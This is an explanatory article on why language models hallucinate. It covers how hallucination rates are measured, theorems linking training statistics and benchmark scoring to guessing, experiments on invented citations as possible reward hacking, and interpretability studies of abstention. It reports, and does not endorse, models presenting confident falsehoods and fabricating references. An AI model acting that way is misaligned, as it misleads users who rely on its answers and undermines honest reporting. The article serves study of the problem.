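# AI hallucinations: why they are hard to detect and costly to remove, and whether a false answer is worse than none

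## What a hallucination is and how it is counted

An AI hallucination is a plausible false statement that a language model presents as fact. Some researchers prefer the word confabulation, which psychiatrists use for false memories that a patient produces without intending to deceive. Language models are the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and their hallucinations range from a wrong date in a history answer to a court case that never took place. These false answers are written as fluently and confidently as true ones. Some have had legal consequences. *New sources of inaccuracy?* (Shao, 2025) includes the case of Air Canada, which was taken to a tribunal after its chatbot misled a customer about fares for bereaved travellers.

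### How a language model produces text

A language model processes text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. Given the text so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats this until the reply is complete. Because of the randomness, the same question can get a right answer one time and a wrong one the next.

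Developers build such a model in two stages. In pretraining, the model predicts each next token in a very large body of text, much of it from the web. An algorithm adjusts the model's parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour) to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The resulting model continues text well but is a poor assistant, because it may follow a question with more questions, as on an exam paper. In post-training, developers make the model usable by first training it on examples of good replies. They then have it produce its own replies, score these with human raters or software, and adjust the parameters to make high-scoring replies more likely.

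Nothing in this process looks up facts unless a developer connects the model to a search engine or a set of documents. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) includes a question asking for the higher heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. A model can easily predict that the answer is a number with one digit after the point, but the number itself is hard to predict if the model did not absorb it in pretraining. The correct answer is 24.8, but such a model can still produce 28.0, in the right format and with the unit attached.

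### Lies, old facts, common myths and misread documents

A liar believes one thing and says another. Shao sets hallucinations apart from human falsehoods on this ground, because the model has no intent to deceive and no awareness of accuracy that it could betray. (A model that someone has trained or instructed to mislead would be a different matter.)

Three other kinds of error are harder to separate from hallucination, since each also produces a false statement that sounds right. A model whose training text stops in 2025 may name an officeholder who has since lost an election; the statement was true when people wrote it. A model may repeat the false but widely written claim that humans use only a tenth of their brains. And a model given a company report may state revenue of 40 million where the report has 14 million. Each error has a traceable origin that suggests the repair, which is newer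 text for the first, better text for the second, and a comparison with the document for the third. In the core case of hallucination, the model composes a falsehood that no source contained, and a person who wants to check it has all the world's knowledge to search.

Researchers draw the line between hallucinations and other errors in different places. In February 2025, Google's AI Overview, the summary that appears above search results, cited an April Fool's article about microscopic bees powering computers as though it were factual. Shao counts this as a hallucination. Under the narrower definition, it is closer to a misread document, because the bees were in the source and the system failed to treat the source as a joke. Most tests can't distinguish the two because graders usually see only that an answer is wrong, so published hallucination rates mix errors with different causes.

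The definition also covers invented citations. A citation asserts that a work with a particular title and authors exists, so if there is no such work, the assertion is false. These are the clearest cases to judge, because a work either exists or does not. Citing a real paper with the wrong year is a lesser error, and researchers have to decide whether to count it. If a user asks for a made-up bibliography for a novel, the invented citations are not hallucinations, because the model is not presenting them as fact.

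Now suppose the model lacks the heating value of coke, guesses, and happens to produce 24.8. The answer is true, so it is not a hallucination, even though the model produced it the same way as 28.0. A test that scores only answers will count the guess as knowledge. How much this inflates the results depends on the test's format. Blind guessing scores 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options, but almost nothing when the answer is a free-form name, date or number.

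The third case is a true claim with a false source. "Aspirin thins the blood, as Smith showed in 1987" makes two assertions, and if there was no such Smith, the second is a hallucination whether or not the first is true. Hallucinations are harder to count when the source exists but does not support the claim. Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors*, a GPT-4-era evaluation, put 1,200 questions to five models and checked more than 40,000 pairs of statements and sources. Four of the models often gave web addresses that didn't work. The fifth was a version of GPT-4 with retrieval, which fetched documents and then answered from them. Retrieval fixed the dead links, but up to 30% of the model's statements were not supported by any source it gave, and nearly half of its responses contained at least one such statement. The 30% measures how often a reader who followed the links would not find the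 claim there. It is not a hallucination rate, because an unsupported statement may still be true.

### Four measures and one benchmark

Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly. An abstention is a reply that declines to answer, such as "I don't know", and a false abstention is one on a question the model would have answered correctly. The hallucination rate, as now commonly defined, is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly. Calibration is how closely a model's confidence, stated or internal, matches how often it is right. About 80% of the answers that a well-calibrated model gives with 80% confidence are correct.

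AA-Omniscience has done the most of any test to spread the use of this hallucination rate. It comes from Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models. Jackson and colleagues built the original version, which had 6,000 questions, using a language-model system that wrote questions from facts in authoritative publications. The questions covered 42 topics across business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science and mathematics. The system then rewrote or discarded faulty questions. It narrowed a vague question about a contract law case by adding the court and the year, and it discarded one that asked when a page of software documentation was last modified, since only a reader of that page could know. It also tried the questions on models from many laboratories and used the results to keep the questions difficult.

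The model takes the test without documents or a search tool. Its instructions tell it to answer only if it is confident and state that abstaining is better than being wrong. A second language model grades the replies into four classes. For the coke question, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct because it lacks the required precision, "28.0" is incorrect, and a reply that the model cannot be certain without a reliable table counts as not attempted. Jackson and colleagues chose a Google model as grader after finding that it agreed with human graders better than three alternatives did.

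With c for correct answers, p for partially correct, i for incorrect and a for abstentions, the measures are:

- Accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)
- Hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)
- Net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The net score runs from −100 to 100. A wrong answer subtracts as much as a right answer adds, and an abstention counts as zero. This equal weighting is a choice, and Jackson and colleagues point out an odd result of it. A model that declined every question would score 0, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models they first tested. Only three of those models scored above zero, and the highest, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8.

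In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) updated its question set by removing questions that had become too easy or that it had made public, revising those with errors or ambiguities, and adding new ones. The current version, v1.1, has 3,000 questions, and each model answers them once, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*. Most models score lower on it than on the old set because the easy questions are gone, but the top score has still risen from 4.8 to 67 in about a year.

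### Why the denominator matters

The model with that top score is Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort, a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it replies. In December 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gave it 79% accuracy and a net score of 67. The net score is right answers minus wrong ones per 100 questions, so Fable 5.2 must have given about 79 − 67 = 12 wrong answers per 100. It failed to answer 21 correctly, so its hallucination rate is 12 / 21, or about 57%. The accuracy and net score are both rounded, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 51% to 63%.

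One model's results on one test can therefore be fairly reported in three ways. The model gives a false answer to 12% of questions. About 13% of its definite answers are false (12 out of 91, leaving partial answers aside). When it does not get a question right, it gives a false answer 57% of the time.

A model can have a lower rate than another and still produce more falsehoods. The table compares Fable 5.2 with other leading models per 100 questions. The figures for the other models are based on Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The numbers of wrong and unanswered questions, and the accuracy of Opus 5.5, are calculated from rounded scores, so rows may not add up exactly.

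| Model (effort setting) | Right | Wrong | Partly right or unanswered | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79 | 12 | 9 | about 57% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 65 | 17 | 17 | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58 | 4–5 | 37–38 | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% |

Fable 5.2 gives fewer false answers than Opus 5.5 and more correct ones, yet its hallucination rate is higher. The rate is the share of false answers among the questions a model does not answer correctly. As a model learns more, there are fewer such questions, so the remaining false answers can make up a larger share of them. If a model correctly answered 20 questions it had previously declined to answer, and nothing else changed, its rate would rise.

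A low rate does not prove that a model knows much, either. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by present standards, has the third-lowest rate on the current list, at 8%, and a program that replied "I don't know" to everything would score 0%. The rate measures how often a model gives a false answer instead of holding back when it has no correct one to give. The denominator suits that purpose, and the gap between Argon and Fable 5.2 is real. But someone who wants to know how many false answers to expect in a day's work needs the wrong answers as a share of all questions, measured on questions like their own. The questions in AA-Omniscience are hard by design, so the 12% shouldn't be applied to simple requests, such as one for a pancake recipe.

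The counts also don't show false abstentions. Gemini 4 Carbon declined to answer or only partly answered about 37% of the questions, and the test doesn't show how many of those it would have got right if it had tried.

Jackson and colleagues describe a low hallucination rate as a sign of good calibration, which is only loosely true. Calibration is how accurate a model's confidence is. Fable 5.2 was right on about 87% of the questions where it gave a definite answer. If it had given each of those answers 87% confidence, it would have been perfectly calibrated on them, but its hallucination rate would still have been 57%. The hallucination rate also depends on how much confidence the model requires before it answers, and a developer can change that threshold without making the model any better at judging its own answers.

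### How the reported rate moves with the method

A model's hallucination rate can depend heavily on its effort setting. Gemini 4 Carbon has a rate of 11% at high effort and 4% at medium effort, the lowest on the December list. A rate quoted for this model without the setting could be off by a factor of nearly three.

Companies' own figures are even less stable. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra with a table of test results that included a hallucination rate. Forlini (2026), in the Fortune article *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, tracked the table through archived copies of the page. At 2:23 in the afternoon, Astra's rate was 4.2%. By 5:20, when most readers could first open the page, it was 2%, and the rate for the older GPT-5.6 Sol had dropped from 12.2% to 9.4%. A day later, both were back at their original values. Astra had the lower rate in every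 version, but Sol's rate went from about three times Astra's to nearly five times, then back to three.

OpenAI told Forlini that results on most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the model version, the software around it and the run, and that the changes were fixes meant to give its best estimate. That is believable, but it means the difference between 2% and 4.2% is within what the company itself regards as noise. Outsiders have little to check OpenAI's explanation against. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Forlini that the technical document OpenAI published with the model has "barely any details about the evaluation" and omits even the number of test questions.

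The same GPT-6 Astra, at maximum effort, has a hallucination rate of 50% on AA-Omniscience. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's 4.2%, because the questions differ and the denominators very probably do too. Without a description of OpenAI's test, nobody outside the company can say how much each difference contributes to the gap. Hallucination rates are meaningfully comparable only within one test, at stated settings.

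### How quickly the figures age

Invented references are the best-known kind of hallucination, and recent models have largely stopped producing them. In 2023 William Walters and Esther Wilder asked ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, to write short literature reviews. They tried to find every work it cited and found that 55% of the citations were fake. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, sent the same prompts to recent models and found that GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely make up references, though some other models still do. Turner (2026), in a commentary on the study also titled *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, reads its charts as showing that the best current models invent references at a rate at or near zero.

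The citation test was one of 50 well-known findings about language models that Queen and Zou, of Stanford, repeated on 20 models from eight developers, released between July 2024 and September 2026. They fitted a trend to each finding and called it expired if a fifth or less of the original effect remained by the end of that period. Of the 50 findings, 22 had expired, including the one on fake citations, and another 17 had weakened. The threshold is lenient, since a fifth of 55% is 11%, so an expired finding can still be a problem. The effect can also stay strong in individual models. For citations, direct results from the newest models are better evidence than the label.

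Subject matter probably also affects how often models hallucinate. Shao mentions a 2025 study in which only 0.6% of ChatGPT's references were invented when the questions concerned scientific topics with a broad consensus. The main papers on such topics appear many times in a model's training data. Queen and Zou list hallucinations in niche domains and invented software package names among the findings that have weakened but still hold. This fits the results from AA-Omniscience, whose questions Jackson and colleagues designed so that only an expert would know the answer. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra belong to the same generation of models that seldom fabricate a paper, but when they do not have the right answer to such questions, they still give a wrong one half the time.

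## Why training and grading reward a guess

The best-known explanation of why models guess appears in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Adam Tauman Kalai, Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang, who worked on it at OpenAI, and Santosh Vempala of Georgia Tech. They argued that pretraining leads a model to produce falsehoods even when every sentence it learns from is true. Post-training could remove these falsehoods, they argued, but developers judge their models largely by tests that give no credit for "I don't know". *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) revised the argument for *Nature* and added experiments. The claim about pretraining rests on theorems, so it is only as sound as their assumptions. There is less evidence for the claim about tests, which concerns how developers behave.

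### Writing true statements and recognising them

A model that gives every date in the year the same probability of being a stranger's birthday can't pick the true date out of a list, and if it has to write a date, it will almost certainly write a false one. Kalai and colleagues prove a theorem, which holds for any language model, that links errors in recognising true answers to errors in writing them.

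Take all the plausible texts that a model might produce and split them into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. An honest "I don't know" belongs in V. Assume that the training text contains no errors. Since the model assigns a probability to each text, it can double as a classifier, which labels a text valid if its probability is above 1/|E| (where |E| is the number of texts in E) and an error otherwise. Now test the classifier on a mixture. Half the texts come from the same source as the training text, and half are errors picked at random from E. Then:

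err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V| / |E| − δ

- err is the probability that the model generates an error. It is a share of everything the model writes, unlike the hallucination rate of AA-Omniscience.
- err_iiv is the share of the mixture that the classifier mislabels ("iiv" stands for "is it valid").
- |V| / |E| is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors. It is small when there are many ways to be wrong and few to be right.
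- δ compares the model with its source on the texts that the classifier accepts. It is the difference between how often the model generates one of them and how often the source does.

The factor of 2 comes from the make-up of the mixture. Each error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the mixture, but the classifier wrongly accepts an error only if the model generates it with a probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice the error's share of the mixture. The classifier can also wrongly reject valid texts, which appear in the mixture at half their usual frequency. The model generates each of these with a probability of at most 1/|E|, so together they account for at most |V|/|E| of its output. If δ is small, the model produces rejected texts about as often as the source does, and any of those texts that aren't valid are errors.

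A birthday missing from the training set illustrates the theorem. There are 364 wrong dates and two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know". If a model gives each date a probability of 1/365, every date falls just below the threshold of 1/364. The classifier therefore rejects the right date along with the wrong ones and mislabels half the mixture. With δ at zero, the theorem implies that the error rate is at least 2 × ½ − 2/364, or 99.5%. The actual rate is 364/365, or 99.7%.

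A model that always replies "I don't know" makes no errors, and the theorem allows for this through δ. The classifier still rejects the right date, but the model puts all its probability on a reply that never appears in the source, because the source contains the date. This makes δ equal to 1 and the bound negative. So a model that can't tell true from false can avoid errors only by departing from the statistics of its source.

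Pretraining tends to keep such departures small. If δ is not zero, either raising or lowering the probabilities of all the accepted texts by a small common factor, then rescaling so that the total is 1 again, would improve the model's predictions of the training text. An algorithm that keeps improving those predictions should therefore end with a small δ. Kalai and colleagues call this a weak form of calibration, and even a model that gave every possible text the same probability would satisfy it. As evidence that real models behave this way, they cite OpenAI's results for GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that scores a model's own replies.

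### Facts that appear only once

The inequality does not show how often the classifier will fail. For facts that follow no pattern, Kalai and colleagues address this with a method for estimating how much a sample has missed, which Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953.

Suppose a training set contains ten mentions of birthdays: five of Einstein's, three of Marie Curie's, and one each of two private people's. Two of the ten are the only mention of that person, so the Good-Turing estimate is that the next mention has a 20% chance of concerning somebody new. This is because if you removed one of the ten at random, there would be a 20% chance that the other nine didn't mention that person, and a new mention stands in nearly the same relation to the existing ten. Kalai and colleagues call this 20% the singleton rate. It is the share of mentions, not of people, and half the people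 in this example appear only once.

The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* contains the proof that connects this rate to errors. Its central step is a change of order. The training set holds no information about the missing answers, so one may as well imagine that someone draws them at random after training has finished. No algorithm can beat chance on answers that do not exist yet, so the classifier mislabels about half of the mixture for those questions. The result, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is:

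err ≥ sr − 2 / |E| − (35 + 6 ln N) / √N − δ

Here sr is the singleton rate, N is the number of training examples, and |E| is the smallest number of wrong answers any question has, which is 364 for birthdays.

Suppose 20% of birthday mentions in the training set are singletons, and a model that always answers is asked 10,000 birthday questions. If the questions resemble the training mentions, about 2,000 of them concern people whose birthdays never appeared. The model guesses on these, getting about five right by luck and about 1,995 wrong. Even if it answers the other 8,000 correctly, it is wrong on just under 20% of all questions.

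Kalai and colleagues round this to "at least 20%". The formal guarantee depends on the size of the training set. It is 18% with 100 million examples but below 8% with one million, where the term with √N alone subtracts 12 points. They also construct a calibrated model that errs on no more than about 20% in the larger case, so the bound is nearly as high as it could be. That model recalls every birthday it has seen, even once, so all its errors are on birthdays it has never seen. The singletons only help estimate how many of those there are. A real model may also forget birthdays it has seen once, which would add to the errors.

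The example needs several assumptions, and the most questionable is that users ask about things in the same proportions as the training text mentions them. The error rate will be lower if users ask mostly about celebrities and higher if they ask about their neighbours. Calibration matters only for ruling out abstention, because if a model always answers, a guess is right one time in 365 however confident the model is.

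The dates must also be unpredictable, but other details often give slight clues to real facts. For example, someone called Noel is more likely than average to have been born in December. *Innovation* (2026) restates a 2024 theorem by Kalai and Vempala, along with a looser version that allows some unseen statements to be up to r times as likely to be true as the average one. Kalai and colleagues cite experiments on actual models by Miao and Kearns that, by their account, largely confirm the relationship between singletons, calibration and hallucination.

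Cleaning the training text would not eliminate these guesses, since the theorems already assume that the text contains no errors. False text would make things worse, but the model guesses because facts are missing from the text. Adding examples of "I don't know" does not solve this either, because they show what their writers didn't know, such as someone's birthday, and the model needs to learn the limits of its own knowledge. The calibrated model in the proof abstains on unseen questions at exactly the same rate as the source text, and guesses the rest of the time.

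Models rarely make spelling mistakes because spelling follows patterns. A model sees "greetings" and "help" so often that it gives "Greatings. How kan eye help?" a tiny probability, and the classifier correctly rejects it. Models also rarely get capital cities wrong, because almost every capital appears many times in the training data and the singleton rate is close to zero. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, uses labels on pet photographs to explain the difference between facts that follow a pattern and facts that don't. With enough photographs, an algorithm can learn to tell cats from dogs, but it can't learn to predict each pet's birthday from any number of them.

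### Why post-training leaves guesses in place

None of this forces a finished chatbot to hallucinate. Vempala said in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a short talk on the work, that post-training could in principle reduce hallucination to zero. It hasn't done so, which Kalai and colleagues blame on the tests.

Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and none for anything else. Guessing a birthday, with a 1-in-365 chance of being right, scores 1/365 of a point on average, while declining to answer scores zero. The same holds for any guess with some chance of being right, so a model that always guesses when unsure will outscore an otherwise identical one that admits it doesn't know.

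Kalai and colleagues show this with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and almost never abstained. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and abstained on the rest. o4-mini ranks first on accuracy, although it gave more than three times as many false answers. Its lead did not reflect greater knowledge, because when the instructions told both models to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%.

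The same scoring can discourage a developer from adopting a fix. Kalai and colleagues had four models answer each SimpleQA question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. For GPT-5, wrong answers fell from about 44 to 14 per 100 questions, but right ones also fell, from 49 to 42. Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 showed the same pattern, and the four models lost between 3 and 13 points of accuracy. A company that ranked its models by accuracy would have rejected the change in all four cases.

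Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks that featured on influential leaderboards in mid-2025 to find out how common such scoring is. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know": GPQA, MMLU-Pro, IFEval, Omni-MATH, BBH, the hardest part of MATH, MuSR, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. In the tenth, WildBench, a language model scores replies to real users' requests from 1 to 10. Its guidelines give a 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help with the problem, and a 5 or 6 to a fair reply with factual errors or hallucinations, so a reply with a made-up answer can score higher than one that admits to not knowing.

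Ten tests is a small sample, and the complaint about rewarding guesses fits some of them better than others. SWE-bench runs tests on a model's software repairs, so a failed attempt doesn't mislead anyone about a fact. Some tests, such as AA-Omniscience, deduct points for wrong answers, but Kalai and colleagues expect a few specialised tests to make little difference while the main scoreboards reward guessing. They propose stating the penalty for errors in the test questions.

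The weakest step in the argument is from benchmark scores to model behavior. OpenAI acknowledges in its summary that "evaluations themselves do not directly cause hallucinations". Scores influence which data, methods and models a developer keeps, but nobody outside the companies can measure by how much. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points to a more direct influence in post-training, where the human raters who score replies often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one. If that is right, post-training rewards guesses even if no one looks at a leaderboard.

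In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) looked for this effect in invented references by comparing openly available models saved before and after stages of post-training. Across 900 questions on law, science and medicine, the rate of fabricated citations rose from 4.8% before post-training to 56.7% after. Asking for sources sharply raised the rate in post-trained models but not in base models, which had only been through pretraining. Naboulsi also trained a simple scorer on surface features of citations, with no information about whether the cited works existed. It rated the post-trained output higher 86% of the time, mainly because that output contained more citations.

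That is what we would expect if rewards for well-sourced answers had taught the models to fabricate. But Naboulsi had also predicted, before collecting any data, that the increase would be largest where the incentive to fabricate was strongest, and that prediction failed. Post-trained models may instead fabricate more because they follow instructions better, even when asked for references they don't have. The experiment couldn't settle the question because it didn't change the reward during training. The low figure for base models doesn't contradict the theorems either, because a base model that follows a question with more questions hasn't fabricated anything.

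### Errors on facts the model has

Invented citations are also hard to explain with the singleton theorem. Authors list their publications on web pages and CVs, and other papers cite them, so few published works should appear only once in a training set. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the singleton rate therefore doesn't explain why models have so often invented references. They suggest the cause may be that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

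They group such cases under "poor models". Their clearest example comes from the 1980s and 1990s, when language models commonly predicted each word from the previous two. The last two words of "She lost it and was completely out of" don't determine whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow, because "out of" also comes last when the sentence begins with "He". If the two sentences are equally common, such a model must be wrong at least half the time, however much text it learns from.

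Modern models process far more context, but they can still answer wrongly when they have the relevant facts. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, wrote 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. One might describe a physicist in terms that fit both Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein, add that this person did not formulate special relativity, and ask which of the two it is. For each scientist, they also asked a separate question about the deciding fact. Error rates ranged from 2.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 37.2% for DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning. Depending on the model and setting, 36% to 80% of the errors came on questions where the model had answered both separate questions correctly.

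The 80% is less dramatic than it sounds because Gemini had both facts for 98% of the questions, so most of its few errors were bound to fall there. Missing knowledge still made errors more likely in every model. Claude Sonnet 4.6, at its lower reasoning setting, erred on 19% of questions when it had both facts and 40% when it lacked at least one. Even 19% is high for a model with all the information it needs. Fame doesn't explain these errors, because models erred less often when the wrong candidate was the more famous one. Hu and colleagues think that strong associations between particular people and particular prizes, posts or fields override the deciding detail, but they could not inspect the training text to check.

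The general inequality still holds for these errors, because its classifier uses the probability that the model gives to "Einstein" as the answer to this question. A model that gives the wrong name a higher probability will therefore also fail as a classifier. But the inequality doesn't explain why the model favors the wrong name or predict how often this happens. These questions also can't test the effect of incentives to guess, because each offered two names and no option to abstain.

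The general theorem, which has a version with prompts, also covers misreading a supplied text, but the singleton theorem does not. When Hu and colleagues put both scientists' profiles in the prompt, errors disappeared in six of eight settings and were at most 3.4% in the other two. Models did worse on everyday questions, even though the prompt contained all the relevant facts. In one, the user asks whether to tow a trailer to a tester who is waiting to check its brakes, or to walk over without it. A model recommended walking. No gap in the training data could account for that answer, since the prompt stated why the trailer was needed. Across 500 such questions, error rates ranged from 3.6% to 36.4%.

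Long reasoning has mixed effects. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. The model receives the word as a few tokens rather than as letters. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, spelled the word out and counted one D. In the scientist test, more reasoning cut Claude's error rate from 23.9% to 6.2% and barely helped GPT-5.2, while Gemini's error rate rose slightly, from 2.5% to 3.2%.

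The theory is of little use for long answers because it treats a whole reply as one item and counts it as an error if it contains a single falsehood. If a biography makes 20 independent claims and each is 99% likely to be true, there is an 18% chance that at least one is false. The theory counts a biography with one false claim the same as one that is invented from start to finish. It also does not describe how an early mistake in a chain of reasoning can lead to later ones.

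### Whether hallucination is unavoidable

In separate work, *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) argue that no language model can ever be free of hallucination. Their proof is based on the diagonal argument, which Georg Cantor used in the nineteenth century to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. They number every model in a given class 0, 1, 2 and so on, and number all possible questions the same way. They then define the truth so that the correct answer to question 0 differs from model 0's reply, the correct answer to question 1 differs from model 1's reply, and so on. Every model in the class is therefore wrong on at least one question. A variation of the proof makes each model wrong on infinitely many questions.

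The proof is sound, but it relies on two choices. First, it defines hallucination as any departure from the single correct output, so an abstention counts as a hallucination unless it happens to be that output. Xu and colleagues themselves note that a model that never answers never hallucinates. Second, it chooses the correct outputs so that the models on the list fail. It gives no reason to think that the facts users ask about, such as real people's birthdays, are arranged that way.

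Even infinitely many errors may not matter in practice. There are infinitely many questions more than a million words long, for example, and hardly anyone will ever ask one. In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) proved that enough good training data can bring the probability of a hallucination as close to zero as one likes, even though the diagonal result remains true. They conclude that a real model's failures come from its data or its algorithm, not from computability theory. But because their proof assumes no pattern in the truth, the data would have to cover nearly every question people are likely to ask, leaving almost nothing unseen in the sense of the singleton theorem.

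Kalai and colleagues counter the claim that hallucination is inevitable by describing a program that answers questions from a database, does arithmetic with a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. It can give the chemical symbol for gold and the sum of 3 and 8, and it never hallucinates. They argue that errors are unavoidable only for base models, which pretraining keeps close to the statistics of their source. Their example does refute the claim that every possible system must hallucinate, but the program would be nearly useless as a chatbot. The number of questions a system can answer without ever being wrong matters more to users.

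For some subjects, it is mathematically impossible for a program to answer every question without error. Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, considered a program that can answer yes, no or "I don't know" when asked whether a mathematical statement follows from a set of axioms. If the axioms are rich enough for Gödel's incompleteness theorem to apply, no program that always replies can say yes to every statement they prove and no to every statement they refute. To avoid all errors, it must answer "I don't know" to some of these statements. The limit does not apply to simpler systems, such as arithmetic with addition but no multiplication, and Imamura stresses that the result gives no estimate of how often real models hallucinate.

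Questions about birthdays and court cases don't present this obstacle. A model could in principle answer the ones it knows and abstain on the rest, but it would need some way to tell which ones it knows. OpenAI points out in its summary that this can be easier for a weaker model. A model that has learned no Māori can decline every question in the language, while one that has learned some must judge whether it knows enough to answer each question.

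## How a model comes to answer when it does not know

At least some models have a rough way of telling whether they know an answer. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced it in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in October 2024. They used the name Michael Batkin, which the model had no information about. When they gave it only the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it continued with "Pickleball". When they asked it in a chat which sport he plays, it apologised and said it could find no definitive record of a sports figure with that name.

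### A default that familiar names switch off

A model's internal computations are long lists of numbers with no obvious meaning. To make them readable, Lindsey and colleagues trained a second model to imitate part of them using 30 million features. Each feature tends to become active for one recognisable thing, such as a sport or a first name. They traced which features raised or lowered the activity of others in producing a reply, then checked the result by turning features up or down in the original model, Claude.

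One group of features in Claude, which Lindsey and colleagues labelled "can't answer", leads the model to open its reply with an apology. Features that are active in any conversation with a user switch this group on, so Claude declines by default. Features for unfamiliar names, such as Batkin, strengthen it. If the question is which sport Michael Jordan plays, features for known people and known answers suppress the group, and Claude replies "Basketball". When the researchers turned up the known-answer features for Batkin, Claude named a seemingly random sport, such as chess. Turning those features down for Jordan sometimes produced words like "Underspecified" instead of basketball.

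The mechanism can fail when a name is familiar but the requested fact is missing. Asked for one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. Karpathy's name had weakly activated several of the features that Jordan's name activates. These suppressed the "can't answer" group, and Claude guessed a plausible title. When the researchers turned the known-answer features down far enough, Claude declined instead. Without any intervention, it also declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of the study's authors.

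Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, describes such misfires as cases where Claude recognises a name but knows nothing else about the person. The Karpathy example is less extreme, since the model got his field right, and only that made the guess plausible. The example also suggests one cause of the invented references that the singleton theorem does not explain.

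These examples were selected from the successes. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their readable model is an imperfect copy of the original. Some interventions also failed. For example, turning up the unfamiliar-name features did not make Claude decline the Jordan question. Most of the effects they did produce required changes much larger than the features' natural activity. They concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

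### Steering models to decline or to invent

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found similar features in three openly available models, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and two versions of Google's Gemma 2. They counted a basketball player, film, city or song as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. Across all four types, some features were active almost only on known items and others almost only on unknown ones. One of the features for unknown items became active on "Michael Joordan" and on a made-up Beatles song, "Turquoise Submarine", while one for known items became active on "Michael Jordan" and "Yellow Submarine".

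When Ferrando and colleagues turned up the unknown-item feature, the smaller Gemma model declined to answer nearly all of 100 questions about unknown items, as well as a question about a well-known basketball player. Turning up the known-item feature made it invent facts about Wilson Brown, a fictional player it had previously declined to discuss. However, it declined only slightly fewer of the 100 questions than before. The effects were weaker in the two larger models.

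The features also affect recall. Later parts of the model normally use the name to retrieve facts associated with it, and they do this less when the name is unfamiliar. Turning up the unknown-item feature weakened this step even for known names.

Ferrando and colleagues found these features in the base model, yet the features also changed how the finished chatbot behaved. Pretraining therefore seems to produce a signal of familiarity, which post-training connects to declining to answer. This connection does not appear to form by itself. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) describes a Classical Chinese language model that had measurable internal uncertainty but never expressed it in its output, even though its training text contained expressions of uncertainty.

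Models may decline to answer for reasons other than an unfamiliar name. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews an experiment in which a very small number of neurons signalled that a question was ambiguous, and changing them led the model to ask for clarification instead of answering. According to *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026), declining for lack of knowledge and refusing a harmful request share an internal basis and become sharply different only in the model's final layers.

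### The margin between answering and abstaining

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied the decision to answer without relying on names. They looked at the logits, the scores that determine each token's probability, just before the model produced the first token of a reply. Nguyen and colleagues identified 17 tokens that open an abstention, such as "Sorry", "Unclear" and the "I" of "I don't know". They treated all other tokens as the start of an answer and defined the commit-abstain margin as:

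margin = highest logit of any answering token − highest logit of any abstaining token

If the margin is zero or more, the model leans towards answering. A margin of 3 means the top answering token is about 20 times as probable as the top abstaining one. The sign of the margin matched whether the model answered or abstained in its full reply 97.6% of the time. In most of the exceptions, the model began to answer and then abstained.

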